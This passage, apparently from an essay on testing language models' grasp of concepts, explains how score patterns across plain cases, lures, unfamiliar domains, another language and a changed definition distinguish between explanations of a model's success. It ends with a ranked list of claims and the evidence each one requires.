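
A score of 27 out of 40 is evidence against guessing, but it also means 13 mistakes. To conclude that the model uses the concept reliably, the tester might require a score of at least 35. A model that is right 95% of the time would score lower than that in only about one block in 70, while a model that is right 75% of the time would reach it in about one block in 23. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, so the 40 stories cannot all be about one subject, such as bicycles.

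### Reading the pattern of scores

Each explanation of a model's success predicts a different pattern. The table gives invented but typical scores out of 40.

| Explanation | Plain cases | Lures | Unfamiliar domains | Another language | Changed definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Surface generalisation | 38 | 10 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Bundle of heuristics | 38 | 28 | 23 | 30 | 8 |
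| Reused representation | 39 | 37 | 38 | 36 | 37 |

A model that only stores pairs has none about tavels, so it guesses. A model that relies on surface generalisation compares the wording of the story with the definition, which works for plain cases but fails on lures. It finds little matching wording in Finnish. After the change, it does no better than guessing, because every story now resembles one of the two definitions.

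A model with a bundle of heuristics might have one rule that links repairs with "yes" and another that links buying with "no". These rules catch some of the lures and may work in Finnish, but they help little with a beehive. They do the most harm after the change, when the model still answers "yes" to repaired bicycles.

Scores far below 20 are also informative. A guessing model would get 10 or fewer answers right in a block only about once in 900 attempts, so a model that scores 10 on the lures is probably following a misleading cue.

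An average would hide this. With 38 of 40 on plain cases and 10 of 40 on lures, a model has

(38 + 10) / 80 = 60%.

Another model with 24 correct answers in each block also scores 60%. The first model's answers follow the wording closely, which leads to errors, while the second model does only slightly better than guessing in both blocks.

Real results may not match any row. Suppose a model scores 39, 37, 38, 22 and 36, doing badly only on the Finnish block. Its translations can then help show whether the likely cause is poor Finnish or a failure to apply in Finnish a concept it was given in English. A large enough bundle of heuristics could also produce the results in the last row of the table. In that case, intervening on the model's activations might show whether the same internal state affects its answers in all five blocks.

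### What a perfect score would show

If a model answers all 200 items correctly, it can use a concept supplied in its prompt. It can apply the concept to new cases and unfamiliar subjects, avoid being misled by wording, use the concept in another language and change it on request. This is a substantial ability, and neither stored pairs nor surface generalisation would explain it.

The result would not show that the model has the concept of a tavel stored in its weights, because the definition was in every prompt. To test that, someone would have to train the model on documents about tavels and then ask the questions without the definition. The experiments on reversed facts suggest that the model would score lower on this test. The prompt does not explain borrowing, returning or being in better condition, so the model's grasp of these must come from its weights. A perfect score would be some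 evidence that it has those concepts too, but weaker evidence, because its training text is full of stories about loans and repairs.

The result also would not show that "tavel" refers to anything in the world, because all 200 items and their answers are text. Piantadosi and Hill would not object to this, but Harnad would want a system that could examine the bicycle, and Butlin would ask what the developers had trained the model to do.

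The 200 answers also fit a quus-like rule under which nothing lent aboard a ship can be a tavel. A few more items would test that rule, but infinitely many other such rules would still fit the answers. Without a reason to suspect that the model follows one of them, their existence is no more an objection to the model than to a person who got the same score.

### Claims in order of the evidence they need

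1. The model can define the concept. One correct definition is enough.
2. The model can recognise ordinary instances. This takes a block of new plain cases and a score that guessing would rarely produce.
3. The model can use a concept supplied in its prompt. It must also do well with lures, unfamiliar domains, different wording and a changed definition, with a separate score for each.
4. The model has the concept stored in its weights. It must pass the same tests without a definition in the prompt, on items that its training data is unlikely to contain in any wording.
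5. The model uses one representation of the concept throughout. This takes interventions that change its answers across tasks and wordings in the way the hypothesis predicts.
6. The model forms concepts in general. The evidence must cover many concepts that the testers did not choose for convenience.
7. The model's words refer to things in the world. Test scores cannot establish this without a theory of reference, and some theories also require facts about the model's training or its contact with the world.
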